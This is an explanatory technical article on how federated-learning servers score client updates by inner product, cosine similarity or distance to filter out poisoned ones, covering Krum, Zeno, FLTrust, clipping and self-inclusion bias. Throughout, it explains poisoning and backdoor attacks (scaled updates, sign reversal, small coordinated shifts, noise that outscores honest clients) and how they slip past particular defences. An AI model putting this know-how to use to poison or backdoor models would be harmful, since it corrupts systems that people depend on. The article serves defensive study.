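# Similarity measures for separating honest from poisoned updates in federated learning

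## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the server's decision

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners keep to themselves. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates without seeing the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *FLTrust* that by then Google was using the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk, and a group of drug companies for drug discovery.

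Federated learning keeps clients' data private, which also makes attacks harder to detect. A client can send a poisoned update, one built to damage the model or plant a behaviour in it, and the server has little besides the update's numbers to judge it by. Many defences therefore score each update by its similarity to a reference vector, which represents the direction training should take. They usually measure similarity with the inner product or with cosine similarity (the inner product divided by both vectors' lengths). The server then reduces the influence of updates that score badly or excludes them.

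### One training round

The model is a vector w of parameters, often millions of them. In each round, the server sends the current w to all clients or a random subset. Each of these clients computes an update u from its own data and returns it. The server combines the updates into one vector using an aggregation rule, applies it to w and starts the next round.

McMahan and colleagues describe two versions of the middle step. In FedSGD, client k computes a single gradient g_k, the vector that points in the direction in which the loss on its data rises fastest. The server moves the model the other way:

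w ← w − η · Σ (n_k / n) · g_k

Here η is the learning rate, n_k is the number of examples that client k holds, and n is the total, so clients with more data get more weight. In FedAvg the client takes the downhill step itself, repeats it many times on small batches, and then sends the result to the server. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes over them in batches of ten takes 300 steps before sending anything. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication this way than with synchronised gradient descent. If each client takes only one step on all its data, the two methods are equivalent.

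A FedSGD update is a gradient computed at the model all clients share. A FedAvg update is the client's model after local training minus the model it received, so it includes the client's drift towards its own data. Its length depends on the number of local steps, so two honest clients with unequal amounts of data can send vectors of different lengths. The server subtracts gradients, which point towards higher loss, and adds FedAvg updates, which point towards lower loss. A defence that compared one kind with a reference vector of the other would therefore invert every score.

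### Why the plain average fails

Suppose ten clients train a model with two parameters, and nine of them send the update (1, 2). If the tenth is also honest, the average is (1, 2). An attacker who controls the tenth client and wants the average to be (−5, 0) only has to send (−59, −18), because the ten updates then sum to (−50, 0).

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single client can force the sum to equal any vector. They took the word "Byzantine" from distributed computing, where it describes a machine that may behave in any way. A Byzantine client may send any vector and may coordinate with other clients.

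The server can limit the length of each update. The vector (−59, −18) is about 28 times as long as the honest ones, and if the server shrinks it to their length, the average is about (0.69, 1.73), which points in almost exactly the same direction as the honest average. This stops the crude version of the attack, but not an attacker who stays within the limit and manipulates direction. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, think a defence should guarantee something about direction. Earlier guarantees often bounded only the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient. Late in training the true gradient is close to zero, so an aggregate can be close to it and still point the wrong way. Xie and colleagues instead require the inner product of the two to be non-negative, because otherwise the loss can be expected to rise.

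### The poisoned updates that researchers test

An attacker can corrupt a client's training data or alter its update directly. Cao and colleagues point out that any attack on the data also reaches the server as a vector sent by the client, so the server faces the same kind of problem in both cases. An untargeted attack tries to make the model produce many errors, while a targeted attack tries to cause chosen errors and leave the model otherwise working. Most experiments use attacks from the following list.

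- Random noise: the client adds random numbers to its update before sending it.
- Sign reversal: the client flips the sign of every coordinate of its gradient, which pushes the model uphill. The attacker needs no knowledge of anybody else's update.
- Label flipping: the client trains normally on data with systematically wrong labels. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, use a version that reverses the order of the classes, so that among ten digits a 0 becomes a 9.
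- Scaled updates: the client multiplies a poisoned update by a large factor so that it survives averaging with the honest ones. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the 2018 paper behind the variant known as model replacement, showed that it can work in a single round.
- Coordinated small shifts: several clients send the same vector, which differs from the honest mean by a little in every coordinate, within the range that honest updates already cover. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, devised the attack, and their attacker estimates that range from the corrupted clients' own data.
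- Inner product manipulation: the Byzantine clients send a negative multiple of the honest average, in the hope of an aggregate whose inner product with the true gradient is negative. The multiple can be small, in which case a plain average merely shrinks and it is some of the supposedly robust rules that fail.
- Backdoors: the model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small logo in a picture, for which it gives the attacker's answer.

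An attacker can try to plant a backdoor with scaled updates or with small shifts. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers one-shot replacement less realistic in practice than slow poisoning over many rounds, but adds that a backdoor from a single client may fade as training continues. This matters when judging a defence that has been shown to work only against very large updates.

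### What each side knows

A claim of robustness means little without its threat model, which specifies what the attacker and the server can do and see. Blanchard and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker whose clients collude and know both the aggregation rule and every honest update. The attack by Baruch and colleagues requires much less. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, use a milder threat model in which malicious clients act independently and each has only its own data and update to work from.

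The server's knowledge varies just as much. Some rules require an upper limit on the number of malicious clients. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, picks the update with the closest neighbours. Its guarantee holds only if 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of Byzantine clients and n is the total, so it allows up to 48 out of 100. A limit that holds for the whole population may still be exceeded in a given round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, at least half of those drawn will be malicious in about one round in forty. Li and colleagues avoid this by having all clients take part in every round, which real deployments with thousands of phones cannot do.

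A server with a clean dataset does not need to count attackers. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from about 100 clean examples and uses it as the reference vector. Cao and colleagues consider such data inexpensive to collect, citing Google, which had employees type on its keyboard to produce it. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that a server that cannot see the clients' data can hardly know whether its own sample resembles them. Their server instead synthesises a dataset from the sequence of past global models, so it needs that history rather than clean data.

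Other defences use history more directly. FLDetector, one of the methods that Dou and colleagues compare, predicts each client's next model from earlier ones and flags clients that repeatedly depart from the prediction. In *Bant*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues combine history with a test of current updates. The server tests each gradient on a small trial dataset and carries over part of each client's weight from the previous round. They allow the set of attackers to change from round to round and even to form a majority. The carried-over weight helps an honest client keep some influence after a bad round, but, as they concede, it also lets a client that turns malicious keep some influence for a while.

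*Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues, 2024) groups most defences by whether they rely on statistics of the updates, distances between them, or performance on clean data. Similarity scores do not all fit into one group, because the reference vector may come from the other clients or from the server's own data.

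### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter that accepts or rejects clients can make two mistakes. It can accept a malicious client or reject an honest one. The true positive rate is the share of malicious clients that it rejects. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) calls this rate recall. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it rejects.

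If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% rejects 18 malicious and 8 honest clients. This leaves 72 honest and 2 malicious updates, so the malicious share falls from 20% to 2.7%. Whether this is good enough depends on whether the server has limited the length of updates. Without a limit, the two malicious updates can ruin the average, as the single client did above. With a limit, they can pull the average only a short way in any one round.

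The 20% figure is generous to the attacker, since *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats 5% or less as the practical range for data poisoning. With 5 malicious clients, the same filter rejects on average 4.5 of them and 9.5 honest ones, so about two thirds of the clients it rejects are honest. With no attacker, it rejects ten honest clients per round for no benefit.

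Some detectors reject honest clients even when there is no attack. Dou and colleagues ran their detectors without any attack and measured detection accuracy, the share of all clients that a detector classifies correctly. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, FLTrust, used as a detector, reached 0.82, which means that it rejected 18 of 100 honest clients in an average round. FLAME, a clustering method, reached 0.57. Some detectors in the same comparison made almost no such errors. *FLAegis* (2025) reports an accuracy close to 0.8 with no malicious client present. These errors are partly due to heterogeneous data. When clients' datasets come from different distributions, honest updates differ a good deal among themselves. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) attributes FLDetector's frequent failures to such data, and Li and colleagues found that some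 aggregation rules break down on it even when every client is honest.

Detection accuracy is also easy to misread. When 30% of clients are malicious, a detector that rejects nobody has an accuracy of 0.70. This seems to be what happened in Dou and colleagues' test of FLDetector on the STL-10 dataset under a mixed attack. They report an accuracy of 0.70, a false positive rate of 1.00 and a false negative rate (the share of malicious clients that the detector accepts) of 0.00. Those two rates would give an accuracy of 0.30, and they match the reported accuracy only if they were swapped. The same is true of other rows in the table, so its accuracy column is safer to quote than its error rates.

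A filter's success at detecting attackers does not show how well the final model works, so Dou and colleagues also measure the model's accuracy on test data. For targeted attacks, they add the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs that receive the attacker's label, because a backdoor can leave test accuracy almost unchanged. Some attacks do little harm even when the filter misses them. In the cyber-threat study, poisoning a quarter of the samples on 40% of the clients lowered accuracy by only 0.81% for spam detection and 1.21% for Android malware. Baruch and colleagues did serious damage with only 20% of clients by choosing their vectors better.

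### Noise for privacy

Data that never leaves the client can still leak through the update. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model whose gradient is non-zero only for words that the user has typed, which hands the server a list of those words. Differential privacy puts a limit on such leaks. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with budget ε and a small failure allowance δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record (or one user) and for any set S of possible outputs,

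Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stricter privacy. The Gaussian mechanism achieves (ε, δ)-differential privacy by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate of the result. The classical formula, for ε below 1, is s = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the furthest that one record can move the result. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, s is about 9.7 times Δ. Clients usually shorten long updates to a fixed maximum norm first, since otherwise Δ has no limit. *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), a survey, advises carefully studying the sensitivity of the messages that participants exchange before estimating the privacy budget. If the client adds the noise itself, the server has to score the noisy update because it never sees the clean one.

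The server's decision has several steps, and a weakness in any of them can undo the others. A score measures how far an update agrees with a reference vector. The more the honest scores vary, the less finely the server can separate honest from poisoned updates. Another rule turns each score into a weight. Privacy noise disturbs the scores and therefore the weights. Any poison that still has weight enters the model, and the harm it does depends on the length and direction of what remains.

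## What inner product, cosine similarity and distance each measure

Defences usually compare an update u with a reference vector r in one of three ways. Write |u| for the norm of u, which is its Euclidean length. For a model with d parameters, the formulas are:

- Inner product: r·u = r₁u₁ + r₂u₂ + … + r_d u_d
- Cosine similarity: cos(r, u) = r·u / (|r| |u|)
- Distance: |u − r| = √((u₁ − r₁)² + … + (u_d − r_d)²)

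Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Agreement means a high inner product or cosine but a small distance. One identity, which follows from multiplying out the square, joins the three:

|u − r|² = |u|² + |r|² − 2 r·u

All three scores therefore contain r·u but treat the length of u differently. The length of r hardly matters for comparing an inner product with a cosine, because every client in a round is scored against the same r.

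Some defences compare updates with each other, using every other client's update in turn as r. *ProDiGy* (2025) names pairwise Euclidean distance and cosine similarity as the most popular measures for this. Most such defences are based on the assumption that honest updates resemble each other and malicious ones differ from them. Defences against Sybil attacks, in which one attacker runs many fake clients, may instead treat close similarity as a sign of collusion. Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, also reject clients whose cosine similarity is unusually high, though they compare each update with the model's current weights. Whether a high score suggests an honest update therefore depends on the reference vector and the attack.

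### Four updates and three rankings

Take a model with two parameters and let r = (1, 0) be a gradient.

| Update u | Norm | Inner product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3), honest | 0.949 | 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| (0.09, 0.03), honest but short | 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.949 | 0.910 |
| (5, −20), poisoned and long | 20.6 | 5 | 0.243 | 20.4 |
| (−0.9, 0.3), poisoned and reversed | 0.949 | −0.9 | −0.949 | 1.92 |

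The long poisoned update has the highest inner product of the four. Its first coordinate contributes 5, and the 20 units it moves sideways contribute nothing because the second coordinate of r is zero. Anyone whose update has a positive inner product can raise it by scaling the update up.

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. It gives the two honest updates the same score, well above the poisoned ones, which is the ranking a defender wants here. But it would also give 0.949 to (900, 300), which would move the model much too far.

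Distance ranks the long poisoned update last by a wide margin. But it also scores the short honest update poorly, at 0.910, not much better than the 1 that an all-zero update would get. The vector (0.5, 0.7) points 54 degrees away from r, yet at 0.860 it is closer to r than the short honest update, which is only 18 degrees off. Honest clients send short updates when, for instance, the model already fits their data.

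Under one common rule, the server accepts every update with a positive score. It accepts the same clients whether it uses inner product or cosine similarity, because cosine similarity is the inner product divided by positive norms, so the two scores always have the same sign. In the table, the server would accept the first three updates, including (5, −20).

### When all updates have the same length

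Suppose the server rescales every update to norm 1 before scoring it, and r has norm 1 too. The inner product is then the cosine, and the identity becomes

|u − r|² = 2 − 2 cos(r, u)

After rescaling, a higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so all three scores rank the updates in the same order. The four updates in the table then have inner products of 0.949, 0.949, 0.243 and −0.949, and distances of 0.32, 0.32, 1.23 and 1.97. The ranking would stay the same if r had a different length, as long as the updates had equal norms. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same fact in a proof to apply an error bound for inner products to cosines of normalised vectors.

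The choice of score can change a ranking only if the updates differ in length. Those differences may carry information about honest clients, or an attacker may have created them. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) recommends cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) against attacks that preserve the norm and change the direction, and Euclidean distance for differences in magnitude. One version of its method uses both, and divides each Euclidean distance by the largest one between any two clients to put the two measures on a similar scale. A single enormous update therefore pushes the scaled distances between all the other clients towards zero, and the Euclidean part then does little to distinguish them.

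### The inner product as a predicted drop in loss

If r is the gradient of the loss F at the current model w, the inner product has a direct meaning. Suppose the server applies u alone, with learning rate η. For a small step, calculus gives

F(w − ηu) ≈ F(w) − η · (r·u)

The update lowers the loss by about η times its inner product with the gradient. With η = 0.1, the first honest update in the table should lower the loss by 0.09 and the short one by 0.009, while the reversed update should raise it by 0.09. The inner product can be interpreted the same way for FedAvg updates if r also points in a direction that lowers the loss.

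The formula predicts that the long poisoned update, (5, −20), will lower the loss by 0.5, more than any of the others. This prediction is wrong for the loss function F(w) = (w₁² + w₂²)/2, which has gradient (1, 0) and value 0.5 at w = (1, 0). The first honest update moves the model to (0.91, −0.03) and lowers the loss by 0.086, close to what the formula predicts for it. The poisoned update moves the model to (0.5, 2) and raises the loss by 1.625, to 2.125.

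The approximation fails because it leaves out curvature. If the gradient never changes faster than L times the distance the model moves, then

F(w − ηu) ≤ F(w) − η · (r·u) + (L/2) · η² · |u|²

Doubling the length of an update doubles the predicted gain but quadruples the last term. The bound guarantees a lower loss only if L · η · |u|² is less than 2 r·u. In the example, where L is 1, the honest update easily meets this condition (0.09 against 1.8), but (5, −20) does not (42.5 against 10).

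### Zeno: measure the drop and penalise length

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, who later wrote *Fall of Empires*, measure the change in loss instead of predicting it. The server draws a small labelled sample and computes the average loss f on it twice, once at the current model and once at the model it would have after applying u alone. The score is

Score(u) = f(w) − f(w − ηu) − ρ · |u|²

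where ρ is a small positive constant. The server drops the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest, where b is at least the number of Byzantine clients. It draws the sample only after all updates have arrived, so an attacker cannot tailor an update to it. In the example above, with ρ = 0.0005, the honest update scores about 0.085 and (5, −20) scores −1.84.

Zeno measures each update's effect on the loss and also penalises its length. Xie and colleagues give the intuitive reason that a short faulty update changes the model less and is easier for the honest updates to cancel. Their proof contains a second reason. Zeno tests updates one at a time, but the server applies their average. This is harmless if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), because the loss at the average of several points is never above the average of their losses, and the proof holds with ρ = 0. Neural network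 losses aren't convex, so two updates might each lead into a valley while their average lands on the ridge between the valleys. How much worse the average can be depends on how sharply the loss curves downwards and on the squared lengths of the updates, which is why the penalty uses the squared norm. If β is at least as large as the strongest downward curvature, ρ = βη²/2 is enough.

The experiments used η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, which corresponds to β = 0.1, but these settings don't establish that the loss of the trained networks curved downwards so little. The paper recommends a small ρ on the assumption that the loss is locally convex, because a large ρ makes the score less sensitive to the loss. With a very large ρ, the server would choose the shortest updates, whether or not they were harmful.

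The tests trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, and each scoring sample had only four examples. With no faulty clients, Zeno converged as fast as plain averaging. With 8 clients training on flipped labels, Zeno did about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better than Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the plain average. When 12 clients reversed the sign of their gradients, only Zeno, of the four methods, did not diverge.

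These results depend on what data the server has. The theory assumes that the scoring sample comes from the same distribution as the overall training data. In the test where clients held different data, the server had access to the entire dataset. That suits volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out pieces of its own dataset, but a federated server doesn't have that access.

### Krum: distances between the clients' updates

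Krum, the best-known distance-based defence, picks the update with the closest neighbours. It needs no separate reference vector or labelled data. Blanchard and colleagues, who proposed Krum, show that two colluding clients can defeat a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others.

Suppose seven clients each send a single number. The five honest ones send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Two colluding Byzantine clients send −95 and −15, which makes the average of all seven numbers −15. The average of a set of points has the smallest sum of squared distances to them, so the simple rule picks −15. The sum for −15 is about 7,680, while the smallest sum for an honest update is about 9,362.

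Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. With n clients, of which at most f are Byzantine, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
3. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score.
4. It uses the update with the lowest score as the aggregate and discards all the others.

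Here n is 7 and f is 2, so each update has three neighbours. The update 1.2 has neighbours 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9 and the lowest score, 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.17. The accomplice's −15 scores 749, and −95 scores more than 24,000. Krum returns 1.2, which is honest but differs from the honest average of 1.0, and discards the other four honest updates. The number of neighbours varies between papers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) leaves out the f farthest updates, while the original Krum leaves out f + 1, so each update here would have four neighbours under the 2023 version.

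An attacker can still get its own vector chosen, but only by placing it near the honest ones. The winning vector's score is no higher than that of any honest update. An honest update's score leaves out the f + 1 updates farthest from it, and at least one of those must be honest. Every neighbour it does count, even a Byzantine one, is therefore at least as close as that honest update. As a result, the distances among honest updates limit how far the winner can be from the true gradient g.

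Being close to g also says something about direction. If a vector v lies within distance R of g, then

v·g ≥ |g|² − R · |g|

which is positive as long as R is smaller than |g|. Blanchard and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for Krum's average output. Their R is the typical distance between an honest update and g, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f. The factor is large. For 20 clients it is about 9.5 with 4 Byzantine clients and about 28 with 8, so the guarantee requires the honest noise to be less than roughly a tenth or a twenty-eighth of the gradient's length.

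Larger batches help meet the condition, since quadrupling the batch size halves the noise. But the condition becomes harder to meet as training proceeds, because the gradient shrinks and the noise may not shrink with it. Xie and colleagues attribute Krum's disappointing results in the Zeno experiments to this.

Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the lowest scores, to Krum, which keeps only one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by the worst-case squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. For 20 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, their formulas put this ratio between 1.29 and 7.77 for Krum and between 1.33 and 4.43 for MultiKrum with m = 16. MultiKrum has the better guarantee,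 but the ranges overlap, so these bounds do not prove that its worst case is better. The experiments they collect from earlier papers favour MultiKrum on both robustness and speed.

### Half-space, cone and ball

If a server accepts every update whose inner product or cosine similarity is above a threshold t, or whose distance is below it, an attacker can choose any vector in the accepted region.

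- With the inner product, r·u ≥ t, the region is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to r.
- With cosine similarity, cos(r, u) ≥ t, it is a cone around r, for any t between 0 and 1.
- With distance, |u − r| ≤ t, it is a ball centred on r.

Let r = (1, 0) and t = 0.5. The half-space contains (0.5, −1000), which is almost perpendicular to r. The cone excludes that vector, since it allows at most 1.73 units perpendicular to r for every unit along r, but it contains (1000, 1000). The ball contains no vector longer than 1.5.

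Of the three measures, only a distance threshold confines accepted updates to a bounded region, a ball, so a defence based on inner product or cosine similarity needs a separate limit on length. *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about its own protocol, which selects updates by inner product. The paper proves a lower bound on the inner product under privacy noise, but selection is random enough that a malicious update may occasionally pass, and the length limit contains the damage when one does.

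A bounded region can still be too permissive. A ball around r with a radius smaller than |r| contains only vectors within a certain angle of r, so it limits direction as well as length. But the radius must be 0.91 to admit the short honest update from the table, and a ball that large also admits vectors up to 65 degrees away from r. If the radius is greater than 1, the ball even admits some vectors that point in the opposite direction to r.

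A penalty on length can also turn the half-space into a ball. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, replace Zeno's measured drop in loss with the predicted one, which is cheaper to compute:

Score(u) ≈ η · (r·u) − ρ · |u|²

Completing the square shows that the updates with a score of at least 0 are those with

|u − (η/2ρ) · r| ≤ (η/2ρ) · |r|

This is a ball centred on a multiple of r, and how much protection it gives depends on ρ. With the values from the Zeno experiments, η/2ρ is 100, and the ball extends to 200 times the length of r. In the example, (5, −20) then scores 0.29, higher than the honest update's 0.09. ρ would have to be about twice as large to reverse that order. Zeno rejects the same vector using the measured loss, with little help from the penalty.

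Zeno++ does not rely on the penalty for this either. The server first rescales every update to the length of its own gradient r, and accepts it if the score is at least −ηε, where ε is a small tolerance. The penalty is then the same for every client, and the test reduces to

cos(r, u) ≥ ρ/η − ε/|r|²

The method applies a threshold to the cosine, although Xie and colleagues describe it as inner-product validation. The threshold falls as r gets shorter, and if ε is positive, every update passes once r is short enough. By then, the rescaled updates are as short as r.

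### Clipping and normalising

A server can limit the length of updates in two ways. Clipping shortens an update only if its norm exceeds a threshold C:

u ← u · min(1, C/|u|)

*SecureAFL* (2026), for example, rescales any update longer than its threshold to exactly that length so that no client has unbounded influence. Normalising gives every update the same length, usually 1:

u ← u/|u|

Clipping with C = 1 changes only one update in the table, shrinking (5, −20) to (0.243, −0.970). Normalising does the same to that update and also stretches the short honest one to more than ten times its length, from (0.09, 0.03) to (0.949, 0.316). Neither operation changes a vector's direction, so (−0.9, 0.3) is still reversed.

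Cosine similarities are the same whether the server computes them before or after either operation, but inner products can change. The long poisoned update has an inner product of 5 before clipping, which ranks it first, and 0.243 after clipping, which ranks it below the honest update at 0.9. A server that ranks clients by inner product should therefore clip updates before scoring them.

Clipping leaves short updates unchanged, so an honest client with little to contribute still contributes little. The threshold C is hard to choose. If C is too large, poisoned updates pass at nearly full length. If C is smaller than every update's norm, clipping is equivalent to normalising, up to a constant factor. Xiang and colleagues give an example in which clipping to norm 2 with a learning rate of 0.1 produces the same steps as normalising to norm 1 with a learning rate of 0.2. They prefer normalising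 partly because nobody can predict the gradient norms of an arbitrary neural network.

*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) tested a wide range of fixed thresholds with 15 clients, five attacks and heterogeneous versions of the MNIST digits. How well a fixed threshold worked depended on the type of attack, how much the clients' data differed and the number of Byzantine clients. None of these is known for certain before training, which is the argument for adapting the threshold to the updates the server receives. Li and colleagues modified an existing clustering defence to withstand amplified updates, and their version, ClippedClustering, also sets the threshold automatically.

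Normalising needs no threshold, and it can serve as a defence with no score at all. Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning Employing Normalized Gradients on Non-IID Datasets*, normalise every gradient and take an average weighted by the amount of data each client holds. The cost grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum has to compare every pair. They measure heterogeneity by the distance θ between an honest client's normalised gradient and the normalised global gradient, so two clients whose gradients differ only in length count as identical. Their convergence proof requires

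(2 − θ²/2) · H > 1

where θ is the largest such distance and H is the honest clients' share of the data. This looks opaque, but the identity for unit vectors gives θ² = 2 − 2c, where c is the lowest cosine between an honest gradient and the global one. The condition becomes

(1 + c) · H > 1

The honest clients together push the model forward by at least c · H, and the Byzantine clients can push it back by at most 1 − H. The condition is that c · H must exceed 1 − H. If honest clients hold 80% of the data, c has to be above 0.25. At 60% it has to be above 0.67, and at 50% no value of c is high enough.

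In the Zeno experiments, the plain average did surprisingly well when 8 of the 20 clients reversed their gradients. The attack left the gradients' lengths unchanged, so the average was roughly the honest gradient multiplied by (12 − 8)/20, or one fifth, and still pointed the right way. With 12 reversed gradients, the factor is minus one fifth, and the update increases the loss. Xie and colleagues note that the average would also have failed with fewer attackers if they had made their gradients longer.

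Cosine similarity ignores length, which makes it less reliable for very short updates, because their direction may be mostly noise. An error of length 0.09 can turn a vector of length 1 by about 5 degrees and a vector of length 0.1 by 64 degrees. *Secure-CHG* (2026) describes the extreme case, late in training, when the average update approaches zero and honest updates are about as likely to have a negative cosine with it as a positive one. An attacker who imitates random noise gets the same distribution of scores. With a threshold at zero, the inner product would separate honest and poisoned updates no better, because it has the same sign as the cosine.

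Normalised updates do not get shorter as the model improves, so the steps may not shrink by themselves. Zuo and colleagues therefore lower the learning rate from round to round. Zeno++ instead rescales updates to the length of the server's gradient, which usually shrinks as training converges. FLTrust, the defence by Cao and colleagues, also combines cosine similarity with normalisation.

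## What an update is compared with

A server can compute its reference vector r from its own data, the updates it has just received, a client's earlier updates or the current model. These sources differ in what the server must have and in how easily an attacker can influence r.

### A gradient from the server's own data

The server can compute the reference vector from its own clean dataset, as in FLTrust. No client contributes to this vector, so it stays useful even when most clients in a round are malicious.

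Comparing client updates with the server's gradient stops being useful when the server's data lack something that the clients' data contain. Suppose the model should recognise handwritten digits and the server's dataset has no 7s. The server's gradient then never pushes the model towards answering 7, so the honest update of a client that holds mostly 7s may score as badly as a poisoned one. Yaldiz and colleagues add that servers in real deployments seldom hold any verified data.

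Public data are one way round this. In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) train a reference model on a public dataset and add an auditor model that detects malicious updates. They tested the pair on electrocardiograms and on recognising human activities. But *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* points out that federated learning exists to learn from private data whose distribution differs from that of public data. A public reference works less well as that difference grows.

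### The average of all updates, and self-inclusion bias

A server without data can compare each update with the average ū of the K updates in the round. This takes very little computation, but the attackers' updates also affect ū. In the earlier example, a single client moves the average of ten updates from (1, 2) to (−5, 0). That client's update then has a cosine of 0.96 with the average, while each honest update has a cosine of −0.45.

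A second problem arises without any collusion or extreme lengths. Each client's own update is part of ū, which inflates its score. This is self-inclusion bias. The inner product of u with the average splits into two parts:

u·ū = |u|²/K + (1/K) · Σ u·u_j

The sum runs over the other clients' updates u_j. If u is random noise in a model with many parameters, it is nearly at right angles to all of them, and the sum almost vanishes. Dividing what remains by both norms gives

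cos(u, ū) ≈ |u| / (K · |ū|)

With K = 10 clients, |u| = 2.1 and |ū| = 0.42, an update u that is orthogonal to every other client's update still has a cosine of 0.5 with the mean ū, because the mean includes u.

The bias tends to grow during training, because the honest updates cancel each other more and ū gets shorter. Individual updates don't necessarily shrink with it. In an experiment in *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) with two clients whose data conflicted, the average update went to zero while the longer of the two updates stagnated and even grew.

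One client's bias also lowers the other clients' cosines with ū. If all K updates are at right angles to each other, the squares of these cosines add up to 1. Ten such updates of equal length each have a cosine of 0.32. If one of them is long enough to have a cosine of 0.68, its square makes up 46% of the total, and the other nine cosines drop to about 0.24.

### Noise that outscored honest clients

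Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, measured the effect in a system that pays clients for useful updates. They trained LeNet-5, an image classifier with about 44,000 parameters, on the MNIST digits. The 30 clients had heterogeneous data, and the server sampled 10 of them in each of 20 rounds. Two clients sent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, which gives a norm of about 2.1. Two more sent zeros, and one resent old updates. A client's score was 100 times the cosine between its update and the average, with negative values set to 0.

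Between rounds 1–5 and rounds 16–20, the mean honest score fell from 72.1 to 28.0, while the noise senders' mean score rose from 6.1 to 48.8. The formula predicted the noise senders' cosines to within 4% in all eleven rounds in which the server sampled a noise sender. In round 18, for example, it gave 0.682 and the measured value was 0.681.

The rise to 48.8 probably understates how well noise did. The four cosines measured in rounds 17 to 20 average 0.61. The average falls to 0.488 only if round 16, when the server sampled no noise sender, counts as zero.

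One version of the system paid only clients with a score of at least 50. In rounds 17 to 20, only clients sending noise reached that threshold. Across three runs, the five adversaries received 24.5% of the tokens in this version and 10.3% when payment rose with the score. Sendros and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking average. The honest score of 28 is also close to the 32 that ten unrelated updates of equal length would get, so a threshold of 50 might have failed late in training even without an attacker.

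The experiment used one small network and an easy dataset, and the round-by-round scores come from a single run. Sendros and colleagues expect the round in which noise overtakes honest clients to depend on the model. It should also depend on the number of clients per round, because unrelated updates of equal length score 0.32 when there are ten and 0.03 when there are a thousand. The server also did not limit the length of updates. If it had clipped the noise to the length of a typical honest update, the noise would have lost much of its advantage.

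### Leaving the client's own update out

The direct remedy is to compare each client with the average of the others:

r = (K · ū − u) / (K − 1)

The noise update has norm 2.1, so |u|² is 4.41. K · u·ū is also 4.41, so the update's inner product with this new reference is zero.

The table shows the effect for nine honest updates of length 1, with a cosine of 0.1 between any two, and one noise update unrelated to them.

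| Length of the noise update | Honest, full average | Noise, full average | Honest, own update left out | Noise, own update left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0 |

When the server compares each update with the average of all updates, the longer noise update scores higher than every honest one. When the server leaves each client's own update out of the average, the noise update scores zero at any length. Honest scores drop too, so the server needs a lower threshold. They still fall a little as the noise gets longer, because the noise remains in the averages that honest updates are compared with.

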